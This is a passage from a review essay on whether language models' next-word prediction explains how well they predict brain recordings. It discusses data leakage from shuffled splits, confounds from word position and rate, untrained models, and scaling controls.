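The remaining gap is between two static embeddings and a large group of contextual models, and any of the many differences between the two kinds of model could have produced it. The gap may not be large in other recordings. In *How well do language models describe the brain?*, Fodor (2025) reanalysed six fMRI datasets with 74 participants in total. To limit autocorrelation, he cut the stories into sentences and estimated one response to each. Contextual models typically did better than static embeddings, but the advantage was modest and varied between datasets.

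A null result with 34 models does not rule out a correlation. At this sample size, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level detects a correlation only if the observed value is at least about 0.29. If the true correlation were 0.3, the test would miss it almost half the time. If it were 0.44, the figure from 2021, the test would miss it about one time in six.

These calculations also assume that the 34 models are independent. If similarities within model families make them equivalent to only 14 independent models, the threshold rises to about 0.46, which is higher than the original correlation. The failures on the three sets of recordings are not independent either, because every test used the same models and perplexities.

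Two other features of the re-test could hide a real relationship. The perplexities come from the linear read-outs trained on Wikipedia, so any errors in those read-outs affect the re-test too. And with only a few hundred sentences or words, an encoding model with 1,600 or more inputs can overfit even with ridge regression. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that this may lower the brain-prediction scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so overfitting would weaken the correlation.

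The re-test therefore removes most of the support these recordings seemed to give the first claim, that better prediction goes with a higher brain score, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### How far the criticism reaches

In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (June 2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviews an earlier version of the paper in detail. He calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about the methodological errors and agrees that researchers should basically never use shuffled splits on data of this kind. He mainly worries that readers will judge the whole field by a problem in one line of work.

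Nastase also argues that most other groups already used contiguous splits. He found contiguous splits or separate test stories in all the papers he lists, though he says he chose papers he knew, and he had worked on several of them. A broader count in the published version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper supports him. Among 28 studies that used other recordings, they found only one with shuffled splits. They found eight studies with shuffled splits altogether, and only one of the eight clearly reported the shuffling.

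Nastase also objects that the recordings are too small and too odd to support general conclusions. Unconnected sentences and short passages may make it hard to measure how much a language model gains from context, and the rhythm of text and pauses may dominate the signal.

The choice of voxels could matter too. Schrimpf and colleagues used only voxels in the language network. Nastase points out that the network's definition favours voxels with a uniformly high response to sentences, whereas an encoding model requires responses that differ from one sentence to the next. Hadidi and colleagues used the same voxels and accept that simple baselines may do unusually well in them.

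The most important objection here is that the correlation has appeared in larger datasets. Nastase cites Caucheteux and King, who scored their models on held-out sentences and found the correlation in about 100 people with fMRI and 95 with magnetoencephalography, a fast method that measures the brain's magnetic fields. He also cites Antonello and Huth's study of podcast listeners.

Hadidi and colleagues largely accept these points in the published version. They restrict their conclusion to the three sets of recordings from 2021 and describe the wider evidence as mixed but leaning positive. They also now standardise each feature using the mean and spread of only the training data. Nastase had criticised the earlier version for using the whole dataset, which lets a little information about the test data into the fit.

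The leak also affects larger datasets. In *LITcoder*, which presents a software library for building encoding models, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared ways of splitting two longer recordings, one of 18 people listening to a 56-minute story and one of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English. As a control, they used features that depend only on distance in time, much like the baseline of Hadidi and colleagues. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones on both recordings. Larger studies are more trustworthy on this point because most of them split their data properly, and their size is a separate advantage.

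Schrimpf's own group has since changed its method. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which has Schrimpf as a senior author, cites the 2024 paper and holds out entire topics or stories. On Pereira2018, this halved the raw brain scores of trained models and reduced those of untrained models even more.

AlKhamissi and colleagues use a stricter split than the re-test by Hadidi and colleagues. They hold out whole topics to test whether the encoding model also works on subjects absent from its training data. Pereira2018 has 24 topics in each of its two experiments, with three or four passages per topic, and Hadidi and colleagues deliberately kept other passages on the same topic in the training data. With passages chosen this carefully, a contiguous split can cover nearly as wide a range of meanings as a shuffled one, which answers a common argument for shuffling.

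### Stricter tests

Even when a story is split into contiguous blocks, the first samples of a held-out block partly reflect words from the training block just before it, because blood oxygen responds slowly. Researchers can reduce this overlap by discarding a few samples on each side of the boundary. When Binhuraib and colleagues did this, scores fell a little further.

Information can also cross the boundary through the language model, because its states for the first words of a held-out block normally depend on the preceding words, which belong to the training data. Nastase recommends resetting the model's context at the boundary, so that it processes the held-out block as a new text, but the first states after the reset then have less context than the listener had.

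Testing on a separate story avoids both problems. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) collected training data from three people who each listened to about 95 stories, or 20 hours. This gave about 33,000 time points per voxel, compared with 1,317 in Blank2014. The participants also heard three test stories, two of them five times and one ten times. Averaging over the repetitions removes much of the noise, including the effects of drowsiness in a single session. This data is much better for comparing models, but the training and test stories were all English podcast stories, so a good score may not carry over to other kinds of text.

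Held-out passages and stories share many words with the training text, so an encoding model could do fairly well by storing the typical response to each common word, without capturing how responses vary with meaning. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested on words that never occurred in the training data, using ECoG recordings from the inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the frontal lobe involved in language.

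An encoding model might still do well on this test by copying the response to "baboon" when it predicts the response to "monkey". To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues also used the response to the most similar word in the training data as a prediction. The encoding model's predictions were more accurate, so it had captured something about how responses change between related words.

Researchers can also test on new participants. If an encoding model fitted to one person's recordings predicts another person's, it can't be relying on when the first person was alert. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) fitted encoding models to recordings from people who heard a story in English, Chinese or French. The models also predicted the brain activity of people who heard the same story in another of these languages. Since the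 sounds and word forms differ, shared meaning is the most natural explanation. But everyone heard the same story, so any response that follows its course, such as one that builds up after the beginning, could also carry over.

Another demanding test is to use the encoding model to choose the test sentences. Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues (2023) fitted an encoding model to responses to 1,000 varied sentences, then used it to find new sentences for which it predicted particular responses. These sentences can be quite unlike those used in the fit, so they are more likely to reveal errors that an ordinary test set would miss.

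All of these tests make it harder for an encoding model to succeed by exploiting closeness in time. But simple features that behave the same way in every text, such as a sentence's position in its passage or the number of words per second, can still predict responses to new passages. Hadidi and colleagues found that these two features account for much of what GPT2-xl predicts, even under contiguous splits.

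### Stimulus texts in the models' training data

In all of these tests, researchers hold the text out of the regression, but the language model may already have trained on it. For example, a chapter of the first Harry Potter book is a common stimulus in fMRI studies. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (Aw and Toneva, 2022) used it with recordings from eight people. Some leading models can reproduce long stretches of Harry Potter word for word, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word for word*.

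A model that has memorised a text gives each next word a probability close to 1, so its perplexity on that text is far lower than its general ability would suggest. Memorisation could raise or lower the brain score. The model's states may match the reader's brain activity better because they represent the characters and the plot unusually well, or worse because they contain more about the coming words than a first-time reader could know. Larger models tend to memorise more, so a comparison across model sizes could mix this effect with a real improvement in prediction.

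*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trains existing models further and keeps the stimulus text out of that training. It then uses this text to measure both next-word prediction and the brain score, with four consecutive sections for cross-validation. Holding out the text is a partial safeguard, because the text may already have been in the models' original training data. A story written after the models' training data ends would be safer, but it would require new recordings.

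## Word position, word rate and word meaning as simpler explanations

If a voxel responds more strongly to the first sentence of each passage, or to longer sentences, an encoding model can learn this from the training passages and use it to predict responses to new ones, without any information about what the sentences mean. Hadidi and colleagues measured how much such simple features could explain of GPT2-xl's performance on Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014.

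### Building the simple features

For Pereira2018, the researchers described each sentence with five numbers. Four encode its position in the passage. For a first sentence, these start as 1, 0, 0, 0, and a blur then spreads the 1 to neighbouring positions, so the numbers for first and second sentences are more similar than those for first and fourth sentences. The fifth is the word count, which also gives the word rate because every sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds.

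Each sample in Fedorenko2016 covers a single word, so there is no word rate feature. The position features are one number that rises steadily from the first word of a sentence to the eighth, and eight more that mark the word's position. For Blank2014, the position features rise at the start of a story and level off within 102 seconds, and the word rate feature is the number of words in each two-second sample.

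With contiguous splits, these few numbers scored as well as static embeddings on Pereira2018, rivalled contextual models on Fedorenko2016 and outscored them on Blank2014.

Hadidi and colleagues also used GloVe to represent word meaning. Adding GloVe to position and word rate improved the score on Pereira2018 but not on the other two datasets, so they left it out for those two.

### Separating features that overlap

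Hadidi and colleagues again used variance partitioning, this time to measure how much of a response's variance GPT2-xl's states and the simple features both explain. For example, the simple features might explain 0.040 of a voxel's variance, GPT2-xl's states 0.042, and the two together 0.046. If they explained entirely different variance, the two together would explain 0.082.

| Part of the response | Calculation | R² |
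|---|---|---|
| Only the simple features explain it | 0.046 − 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Only GPT2-xl explains it | 0.046 − 0.040 | 0.006 |
| Both explain it | 0.040 + 0.042 − 0.046 | 0.036 |

By the same formula as for the autocorrelation baseline, the simple features cover 1 − (0.046 − 0.040) / 0.042, or about 86 percent, of what GPT2-xl explains. GPT2-xl therefore adds little to the simple features, which consist of five numbers and some word vectors. But GPT2-xl also covers 90 percent of what the simple features explain (0.036 out of 0.040), so the calculation can't show which set reflects what the brain responds to.

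The joint fit needs some care because the two sets differ so much in size. Ordinary ridge regression applies a single penalty to all the weights. A penalty strong enough to stop the 1,600 weights for GPT2-xl from fitting noise may also shrink the five weights for position and word count so far that the regression hardly uses them. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own penalty and minimises

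Σₜ (y(t) − b₁·x₁(t) − b₂·x₂(t))² + λ₁‖b₁‖² + λ₂‖b₂‖²

where x₁ holds the simple features and x₂ the model's states. Cross-validation picks λ₁ and λ₂, and it can do so separately for each voxel. If one set doesn't help to predict a voxel, its best penalty is very large, its weights shrink almost to zero, and the set effectively drops out.

In a vision example from *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022), features that described the objects and actions in a film predicted activity in low-level visual areas. This doesn't show that these areas represent objects, because objects and motion go together in natural films. When motion features were fitted at the same time, the regression dropped the object features in low-level areas but kept them in areas further along the visual pathway. Language researchers use banded ridge regression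 for similar reasons. *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*, for instance, fits eight sets of language features together with two that describe the sound and the moving image.

Variance partitioning itself works best with two or three sets. Three sets already produce seven separate parts, and ten would produce 1,023.

The covered share can also be too high if the joint fit overfits. For example, if the extra 1,600 weights lower the joint score on test data from 0.046 to 0.043, the covered share rises from 86 to 93 percent, even though the brain and the model are the same. Hadidi and colleagues never let the joint score fall below GPT2-xl's own score, which limits this error but doesn't remove it.

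### What the simple features cover

With contiguous splits, the simple features covered most of what GPT2-xl explained on all three datasets.

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT2-xl's explained variance covered | Where GPT2-xl adds significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Position, word rate, GloVe | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | Position | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
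| Blank2014 | Position, word rate | nearly 100% | none of 60 brain regions |

The test used for the last column was biased in favour of GPT2-xl because it treated neighbouring samples as independent, which makes a small improvement look more significant than it is. Hadidi and colleagues got similar results with three other models: RoBERTa-Large (a BERT-style model), the recurrent model RWKV, and a recent Llama model.

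On Pereira2018, with two of the three ways of pooling tokens, GPT2-xl scored significantly higher than the simple features across the ten participants. It had no significant lead on the other two datasets.

GloVe represents word meaning, which is part of language, so the table does not show that over 80 percent of GPT2-xl's success is an artefact. Position may also stand in for something linguistic, as Hadidi and colleagues caution. In one of the two Pereira2018 experiments, many passages organise their information in the same way, so a sentence's place in the passage is related to its content. In Fedorenko2016, many sentences have a similar grammatical structure, and activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the sentence's meaning. Word position rises in the same way, so it will predict that activity whether the brain is tracking position or building meaning.

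The linguistic interpretation is less plausible for Blank2014, because the position features mostly capture a change in the signal at the start of each story. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth had already noticed such a change in their podcast data and therefore dropped the first 100 seconds of each story from their test data. Few other studies have controlled for position, so the same problem may affect other recordings of people listening to stories.

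### Untrained models

An untrained model has learned nothing about language, but it can still predict brain activity to some extent. Some researchers put its brain score at about half that of a trained model. Pasquiou and colleagues say earlier work found that training improves brain scores by about 50 percent on average, which would make the untrained score about two thirds of the trained one.

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that a model's architecture "appears to substantially contribute to neural fit". On this view, the way a transformer combines words resembles what the brain does even before any training. They ruled out one trivial explanation, the number of inputs to the regression, by showing that random vectors as long as GPT2-xl's did not predict the recordings reliably. According to Hadidi and colleagues, other researchers went further and suggested thinking of the brain's language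 system as an untrained encoder that feeds a trainable decoder.

Word position and word rate offer a simpler explanation for how an untrained model can predict brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues tested GPT2-xl with random weights, averaging over five random initializations. On all three datasets, position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as the untrained model did. They accounted for over 98 percent of what the model explained, and adding the model to them did not significantly improve predictions in any voxel, electrode or region.

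An untrained GPT-2 could carry this information because it adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's place in the text. Before training these vectors are random, but they are the same for every text, so a linear regression can estimate where in the passage a state comes from. Summing the states of all the tokens in a sentence gives a result that also reflects how many tokens there were. Random word vectors don't mark position, which may be why they failed where the untrained model succeeded.

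This weakens the argument for architecture on these recordings, but it doesn't settle the question for other datasets. Caucheteux and King found that untrained transformers also predicted brain activity in their own, much larger dataset. The average correlation across voxels was highly significant but only 0.019. A correlation that small could come from position, word length or repeated words as easily as from architecture.

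Two kinds of experiment could help show whether untrained transformers predict brain activity because they carry simple features, such as word position, or because of how they combine words. The first would use longer recordings and fit brain activity with the transformer and the simple features together. The simple features would be position, word rate and a random but fixed vector for each word. If the transformer still improved the predictions, the way it combines words would probably be the reason. The second would break the link between position and content in the stimulus text, for example by presenting unrelated sentences of varying length in random order. An untrained model that relied on position in the passage would then lose its advantage, while one that combined words in a brain-like way should keep it.

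### Word order and word meaning

Another way to find out what an encoding model uses is to alter the text that the language model reads. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did this with the 627 sentences of Pereira2018. They fitted an encoding model to predict brain responses to the original sentences from GPT2-xl's states for those sentences, then tested how well it predicted responses to the originals from states for altered versions. If an alteration leaves the score almost unchanged, the encoding model must make little use of the information that the alteration removed.

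| Text given to GPT2-xl at test | Correlation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 | |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| Three, five or seven swaps | 0.29 | 17% |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | 0.28 | 20% |
| Nouns only | 0.21 | 42% |
| Function words only | 0.06 | 83% |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 | 13% |
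| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| Random sentence | 0.01 | 98% |

When Kauf and colleagues reversed the word order of sentences, making them ungrammatical, the encoding model kept about three quarters of its score. When they kept only the function words, such as "the" and "of", the model did about as well as with a list of random words (0.03). They conclude that the meaning of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) matters much more than grammatical structure.

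They also found a link with next-word prediction. Across 14 versions of the text, including the original, the more a version raised GPT2-xl's average surprisal, the more it tended to lower the brain score (a correlation of 0.58). Unlike the 2021 study, this comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the text. It is weak evidence that prediction matters, because deleting a sentence's content words removes most of its meaning and also makes the remaining words harder to predict. Surprisal would then rise and the brain score would fall even if neither depended on the other.

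The larger problem is that Kauf and colleagues used shuffled splits, and some of their results look like effects of the leak. Replacing a sentence with another from the same passage reduced prediction accuracy by only 13 percent, while replacing it with one on the same topic from anywhere in the dataset reduced it by 68 percent. This difference could be an effect of meaning, since two sentences from one passage are closer in meaning than two that merely share a topic. It would also appear if the encoding model had learned each passage's typical response and needed only to recognise the passage.

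The 13 percent is also hard to interpret because a little over half of the sentences in that condition kept their own states in the main analysis. The test set often contained no other sentence from the same passage to swap in. When Kauf and colleagues repeated the analysis with two large splits instead of five, that share fell to about 17 percent, and the overall pattern held.

Holding out whole passages lowered the correlation for the original sentences from 0.35 to about 0.10. The ranking of the alterations may well stay the same under this split, since the leak doesn't obviously favour nouns over word order, but the percentages in the table are based on a score that came largely from the leak.

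Hadidi and colleagues tested word meaning and grammar on the same recordings with contiguous splits. To isolate grammar, they made 100 versions of each sentence by replacing its content words with random ones that had the same grammatical roles, then averaged GPT2-xl's states over those versions. Position and word rate accounted for over 80 percent of what these grammatical features explained, and the features added significant explanatory power in practically no voxels. For GloVe, which represents word meaning, position and word rate accounted for only about 55 percent of what it explained, and it added explanatory power in 7.6 percent of voxels.

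This is consistent with Kauf and colleagues' conclusion that word meaning matters more than grammar. It also shows that Pereira2018 is a poor dataset for comparing meaning with grammar, because both overlap heavily with a sentence's position and length. An fMRI response to a whole sentence may also be too coarse to show effects of grammar that a faster method would detect.

### Stricter controls

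Position, word rate and GloVe account for most of the score on three small datasets, which leaves open whether models do better elsewhere. Jia ran a much stricter set of tests on three other datasets, two recorded with electrodes inside the skull and one with magnetoencephalography. The procedure, L-PACT, has four requirements:

- The model's states must predict held-out brain activity better than basic features and better than every one of a set of controls.
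- The pattern of a model's scores across brain areas must resemble the pattern found when one brain area predicts the others.
- Removing one kind of information from the states, such as surprisal, must hurt the matching predictions more than the rest.
- The result must come reasonably close to how well brain recordings predict each other.

Each control keeps some properties of the model's states and destroys others. One shifts the states in time relative to the recording, so they change as smoothly as before but no longer match the words. Another shuffles the order of the tokens, and a third replaces the states with random numbers that have the same autocorrelation.

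None of the 146 final comparisons met any of the four requirements. Many results would have looked positive under looser rules. In 196 of 414 comparisons, for example, the model's states did better than the basic features but worse than one of the controls. To check that the requirements could be met, Jia ran the tests on simulated data with a known signal, which met all four. In one of the three datasets, one run of brain recordings also met the second requirement when Jia used it in place of a language model.

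The result is weaker evidence against language models than it sounds. Jia reports that only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive raw correlation. Other groups routinely get positive scores from similar models, so the encoding models here may have worked badly, leaving little for the controls to explain. Each model also had to beat the best of several noisy controls, and a control could win by luck. Shuffling the tokens changes their order but keeps the same words, so a model whose score reflects word meaning could fail this test even though word meaning is a real property of the text. Jia acknowledges that strict controls can absorb real effects of language. The language models were also small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights).

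Parra (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* by comparing models trained on different kinds of data. Protein models have much the same design as BERT but learn to fill in gaps in protein sequences instead of sentences. Parra compared three of them with 19 models trained on text, using 243 sentences and six participants from Pereira2018. Relative to the noise ceiling, the protein models had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the lowest score for a text model was 0.23.

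This makes it unlikely that any large trained network would do well on these recordings. It is weaker evidence of what the text models learned that helps. GloVe also learns from text, and the contrast would be the same if brain scores came entirely from word meanings. The protein models may also be too easy to beat, because their vocabulary consists mainly of amino acids and so they may not distinguish one English word from another.

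Parra also removed the information about word position from the text models, and brain scores fell by as much as 0.4. Parra takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters. The simple features offer another possible explanation, at least for the GPT-style models. Parra averaged these models' states over all the tokens in a sentence, and an average of position vectors depends on the number of tokens. Removing the vectors therefore removes information about sentence length as well as word order. It also disrupts every later layer, because the model was trained with them. Parra reports using five 80/20 splits but doesn't say whether the splits kept passages together, so the leak may affect these scores too.

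### What is left for next-word prediction to explain

If simple features account for most of the brain activity that language models explain, better next-word prediction can improve a model's fit to brain activity only through the small part that remains. Word position and word count are equally available to models that are good and bad at predicting the next word. GloVe's vectors ignore context, so whatever they account for cannot depend on how well a model uses context to predict the next word.

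In the invented example, GPT2-xl explained 0.042 of the variance, including only 0.006 beyond what the simple features explained. Suppose a better next-word predictor raises that 0.006 by a third, to 0.008. The total variance explained would then be 0.044, and the correlation between predicted and recorded responses would rise from about 0.205 to 0.210. With 627 sentences, the sampling error of a single voxel's correlation is about 0.04, eight times the difference. Averaging over voxels and participants reduces this error, and two models tested on the same recordings share much of it. But averaging helps less when there are few participants and noise is shared, and Pereira2018 has only ten participants, while voxels in one brain share a good deal of noise.

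These recordings could therefore fail to show a benefit from better prediction. This weakens the null result of the re-test, in which next-word prediction and brain score no longer correlated among contextual models. The original correlation is also harder to interpret, because models could differ in the part of the brain score that simple features explain. Some models may store position or sentence length in a form that a linear regression can use more easily, which can raise their brain scores without any improvement in next-word prediction. How researchers pool the tokens also affects how easily the regression can use this information.

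A more direct test would correlate each model's perplexity with how much the model improves predictions of brain activity beyond position, word rate and static embeddings. With a few hundred sentences per person, that improvement is too small to measure well for one model, let alone to compare across 34.

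## Larger models and longer training

Researchers can lower a language model's perplexity by making the model larger or training it for longer, but both also change other properties of the model. Several groups have measured how brain scores change with size and training, some using far longer recordings than those in the three datasets from 2021.

### Brain scores in larger models

In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth used their long podcast recordings to compare six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six were trained on 180 billion tokens. Between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, the average correlation across the cortex rose by about 15 percent, a relative gain that would take a correlation of 0.100 to 0.115. The correlation stopped rising above 30 billion parameters.

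Perplexity had almost stopped improving when brain scores levelled off, so the plateau may not mean that brain scores stopped improving with prediction. Perplexity was 35.9 for the smallest model, 17.4 at 30 billion parameters and 16.6 at 66 billion. Next-word loss therefore fell by 0.73 up to 30 billion parameters, but by only 0.05 from 30 to 66 billion. If brain scores rose linearly as loss fell, going from 30 to 66 billion would add about one percentage point to the 15% gain seen up to 30 billion.

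Antonello, Vaidya and Huth suspect that the regression cancelled any such gain. It used four delayed copies of each state, so it had to fit 28,672 weights per voxel for the 30-billion-parameter model and 36,864 for the 66-billion-parameter model, with only about 33,000 time points. The study did not equalise the number of features across models.

In *Scale matters*, Hong and colleagues found a similar trend with ECoG. Ten epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words, and the analysis covered 160 electrodes that responded to language. The models came from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2) and had between 82 million and 70 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on the transcript of the same podcast.

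Larger models had lower perplexity and higher brain scores, up to about 7 billion parameters. Beyond that size, perplexity kept falling but brain scores levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did significantly worse than some smaller ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that the largest models learn rare patterns of language that hardly occur in a 30-minute podcast. This is plausible, but the largest models also had more features than the podcast had words, which made the regression difficult, as in the fMRI study.

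The four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text and differ mainly in size, so comparing them better isolates the effect of size. The three larger models predicted brain activity significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes.

In *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) tested 28 models from eight families on recordings of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English. They averaged the recordings across participants, held out whole runs for testing, and scored the quarter of voxels that responded most reliably. The average correlation rose from about 0.40 for the smallest models, with 124 million parameters, to about 0.46 for the largest, with up to 14.2 billion.

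Across the 28 models, brain score correlated at 0.95 with the logarithm of model size and at −0.91 with perplexity on WikiText-2. Size and perplexity are too closely correlated across these models to separate their relationships with brain score. But among the ten models with more than 3 billion parameters, size no longer correlated significantly with brain score (0.30), while perplexity still did (−0.86). Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, also correlated significantly with brain score (0.83).

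This is some of the better evidence that performance matters beyond size, but it comes from only ten models. Two of them belong to the older OPT family, which did worse than newer families on both language tasks and brain score, and these two may account for much of the correlation. The families also use different tokenizers, which makes their perplexities hard to compare.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier focused on the difference between the brain's left and right hemispheres. Damage to the left hemisphere is much more likely to disrupt language, yet earlier encoding models had predicted both hemispheres about equally well. In their data, small models also fitted both about equally, but larger models increasingly fitted the left better. This difference in fit correlated at 0.89 with the logarithm of model size. It also grew with model size in recordings of Chinese and French listeners, though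 the French comparison included only four models.

The number of features does not easily explain the asymmetry, because each model supplies the same features for both hemispheres, and untrained models of different sizes showed no such trend. Cleaner recordings on the left do not explain it either, because the asymmetry remained after the researchers divided each voxel's score by an estimated noise ceiling. Larger models therefore seem to learn something that improves predictions more for the left hemisphere than the right. That could be better representations of word meaning or of how the parts of a story connect, as easily as better next-word prediction.

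### Why the number of features matters

A hidden state in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, and one in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 9,216. The regression therefore has twelve times as many features to combine for the larger model, which can raise the brain score even if the extra features add no information about language.

Suppose a text has 1,000 different words, a voxel has a fixed response to each one, and each word is assigned a random vector that stays the same wherever the word appears. If the vectors have 1,000 numbers, a weighted sum of those numbers can reproduce all 1,000 responses exactly. With 300 numbers, it can capture only about 30 percent of the variation between words on average, and with 768, about 77 percent. Because the same words recur in held-out passages, longer random vectors can predict the voxel's responses to new text better, provided there is enough data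 to estimate the weights.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier saw this effect in their own baselines, where random word vectors with 1,024 numbers had higher brain scores than those with 300. They still used the full width of every language model, so their correlation between model size and brain score includes whatever the extra width contributed.

Width can also lower a brain score, because ridge regression does not fully prevent overfitting. Extra width is therefore likely to help most when recordings are long, and may lower the score when they are short.

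All three studies also report each model's best layer, which favours models with many layers. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier choose the best layer separately for each voxel. Making the vectors equally long does not remove the advantage of having more layers.

### Comparing large models with their untrained twins

*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) controlled for width by comparing each trained model with an untrained copy of the same size. The study used models from the Pythia family, with states of 512 to 5,120 numbers. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. Pythia's developers also released checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training.

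One study ran 20 tests, comparing states from four depths in each model with two fMRI datasets and three datasets of reading times. On most datasets, larger untrained models scored higher than smaller ones. The gain from training (the trained model's score minus the untrained model's) shrank significantly with model size in 14 of the 20 tests. On both fMRI datasets, it fell to about zero in models with more than a few billion parameters.

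Lin and colleagues conclude that larger models predict human data better mainly because they have more features. They also suggest that larger models are less like human language processing, but this follows less directly. For example, a trained model's score could rise from 0.20 to 0.24 as it grows, while the score of its untrained version rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The gain from training would shrink from 0.10 to 0.04, even though the trained model predicts the brain better than before.

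Even if training produces no gain, the trained and untrained models could predict brain activity in different ways. The untrained model might rely on a stored response for each common word, while the trained one uses similarities in meaning. Subtracting one correlation from the other would not reveal this difference, but variance partitioning could test for it.

The total of 14 also makes the fMRI evidence look stronger than it is, because the decline was significant in only about half of the eight fMRI tests. On Pereira2018, Lin and colleagues followed the procedure of the 2021 study, so neighbouring sentences probably appeared in both the training and test data. Wider untrained models may benefit more from this leak. The baseline features included sentence position and length, but these do not remove the leak. On the other fMRI dataset, with 78 listeners, trained models from five other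 families showed no significant trend with size even before the control.

The study still shows that width alone can make brain prediction improve with model size. Without a control for width, such a trend does not show that larger models learned more about language.

### Giving every model the same number of features

Another remedy is to reduce every state to the same length. Hong and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and kept 50 numbers per state. Brain scores fell for every model, but larger models still scored higher. One reviewer pointed out that the largest models seemed to lose the most. Hong and colleagues replied that the method can discard directions in which the states vary little but which still help predict brain activity.

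This control is harder to interpret because, according to their methods section, they computed the components separately for the training and test portions of the podcast. If so, the seventh number in a training state and the seventh number in a test state could describe different directions, or the same direction with its sign reversed. The regression would then apply its weights to the wrong features. This might explain part of the general fall in scores, though there is no obvious reason it would create a trend in favour of larger models. The control would still be more convincing if it were repeated with one set of components, computed on the training data and applied to both portions.

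AlKhamissi and colleagues instead selected 128 units from each model, where a unit is one of the numbers in the model's states. They chose the units that responded most selectively to sentences, by adapting the test neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. Across eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, size no longer predicted brain score, and the average score declined from 1 billion parameters upwards.

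The limit of 128 units keeps only about 0.1 percent of the 131,072 numbers that the layers of Pythia-6.9B produce for each token (32 layers with 4,096 each). If knowledge is spread over more units in a larger model, the selection will miss more of it. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly answer this objection by repeating the comparison with 1,024 and 4,096 units, which hardly changed the ranking of the models.

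| Study | Recordings | Brain score as models grow | Control for number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonello, Vaidya and Huth | fMRI, 3 people, 20 hours each | Rises to 30 billion parameters, then levels off | None |
| Hong and colleagues | ECoG, 10 people, 30 minutes | Rises to about 7 billion, then levels off | 50 components; rise remains |
| Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier | fMRI, 49 people, about 90 minutes | Rises to 14 billion, though not clearly above 3 billion | None |
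| Lin and colleagues | Two fMRI datasets, plus reading times | Rises on one fMRI dataset | Untrained twins; gain from training shrinks |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Five datasets, fMRI and ECoG | No rise | 128 selected units |

The disagreement could come from the controls or from the recordings. Two of the three studies that found a clear rise recorded brain activity while people listened to more than an hour of continuous speech, while the two that found little benefit relied largely on short texts or small samples. Applying all the controls to a long recording would be the obvious way to find out, but no study in the table did this.

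A wider model can represent more distinctions between words and contexts, and the brain may make some of the same distinctions. When every model is limited to the same number of features, such as 50 or 128, the comparison shows whether a large model's selected features are better than an equal number from a small model, but it cannot show whether the large model contains more useful information in total.

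Comparing existing models that have the same width but differ in how well they predict words partly avoids this problem. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tested OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers. They found lower brain scores for the OPT family than for newer families such as Qwen and Mistral, and the number of features or layers can't explain a difference between models of the same shape. In the podcast data of Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, the best LLaMA model scored about 5 percent higher than the best OPT model, even though its states were slightly shorter (6,656 numbers compared with 7,168).

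These comparisons suggest that what a model learns in training affects its brain score at a given width. They don't isolate the effect of next-word prediction, because the newer models also trained on more text and different text. LLaMA, for example, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as OPT.

Model size can also change while prediction of the stimulus text stays almost the same. The supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025) gives the average next-word loss on the study's test sentences as 4.876 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 4.873 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Better prediction of those sentences could hardly explain a difference in brain score between two such models.

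### Following one model through training

Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids the problem of width, because the model's vectors stay the same length throughout training. Researchers can then see whether brain score rises as next-word loss falls.

Caucheteux and King studied both training and architecture, using recordings from 102 people who each read 400 unconnected sentences. They concluded that a model's resemblance to the brain depends primarily on how well it predicts words from context. But Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier report that brain scores in this study levelled off and then fell somewhat as prediction kept improving. They suggest that the models had become too specialised in predicting words.

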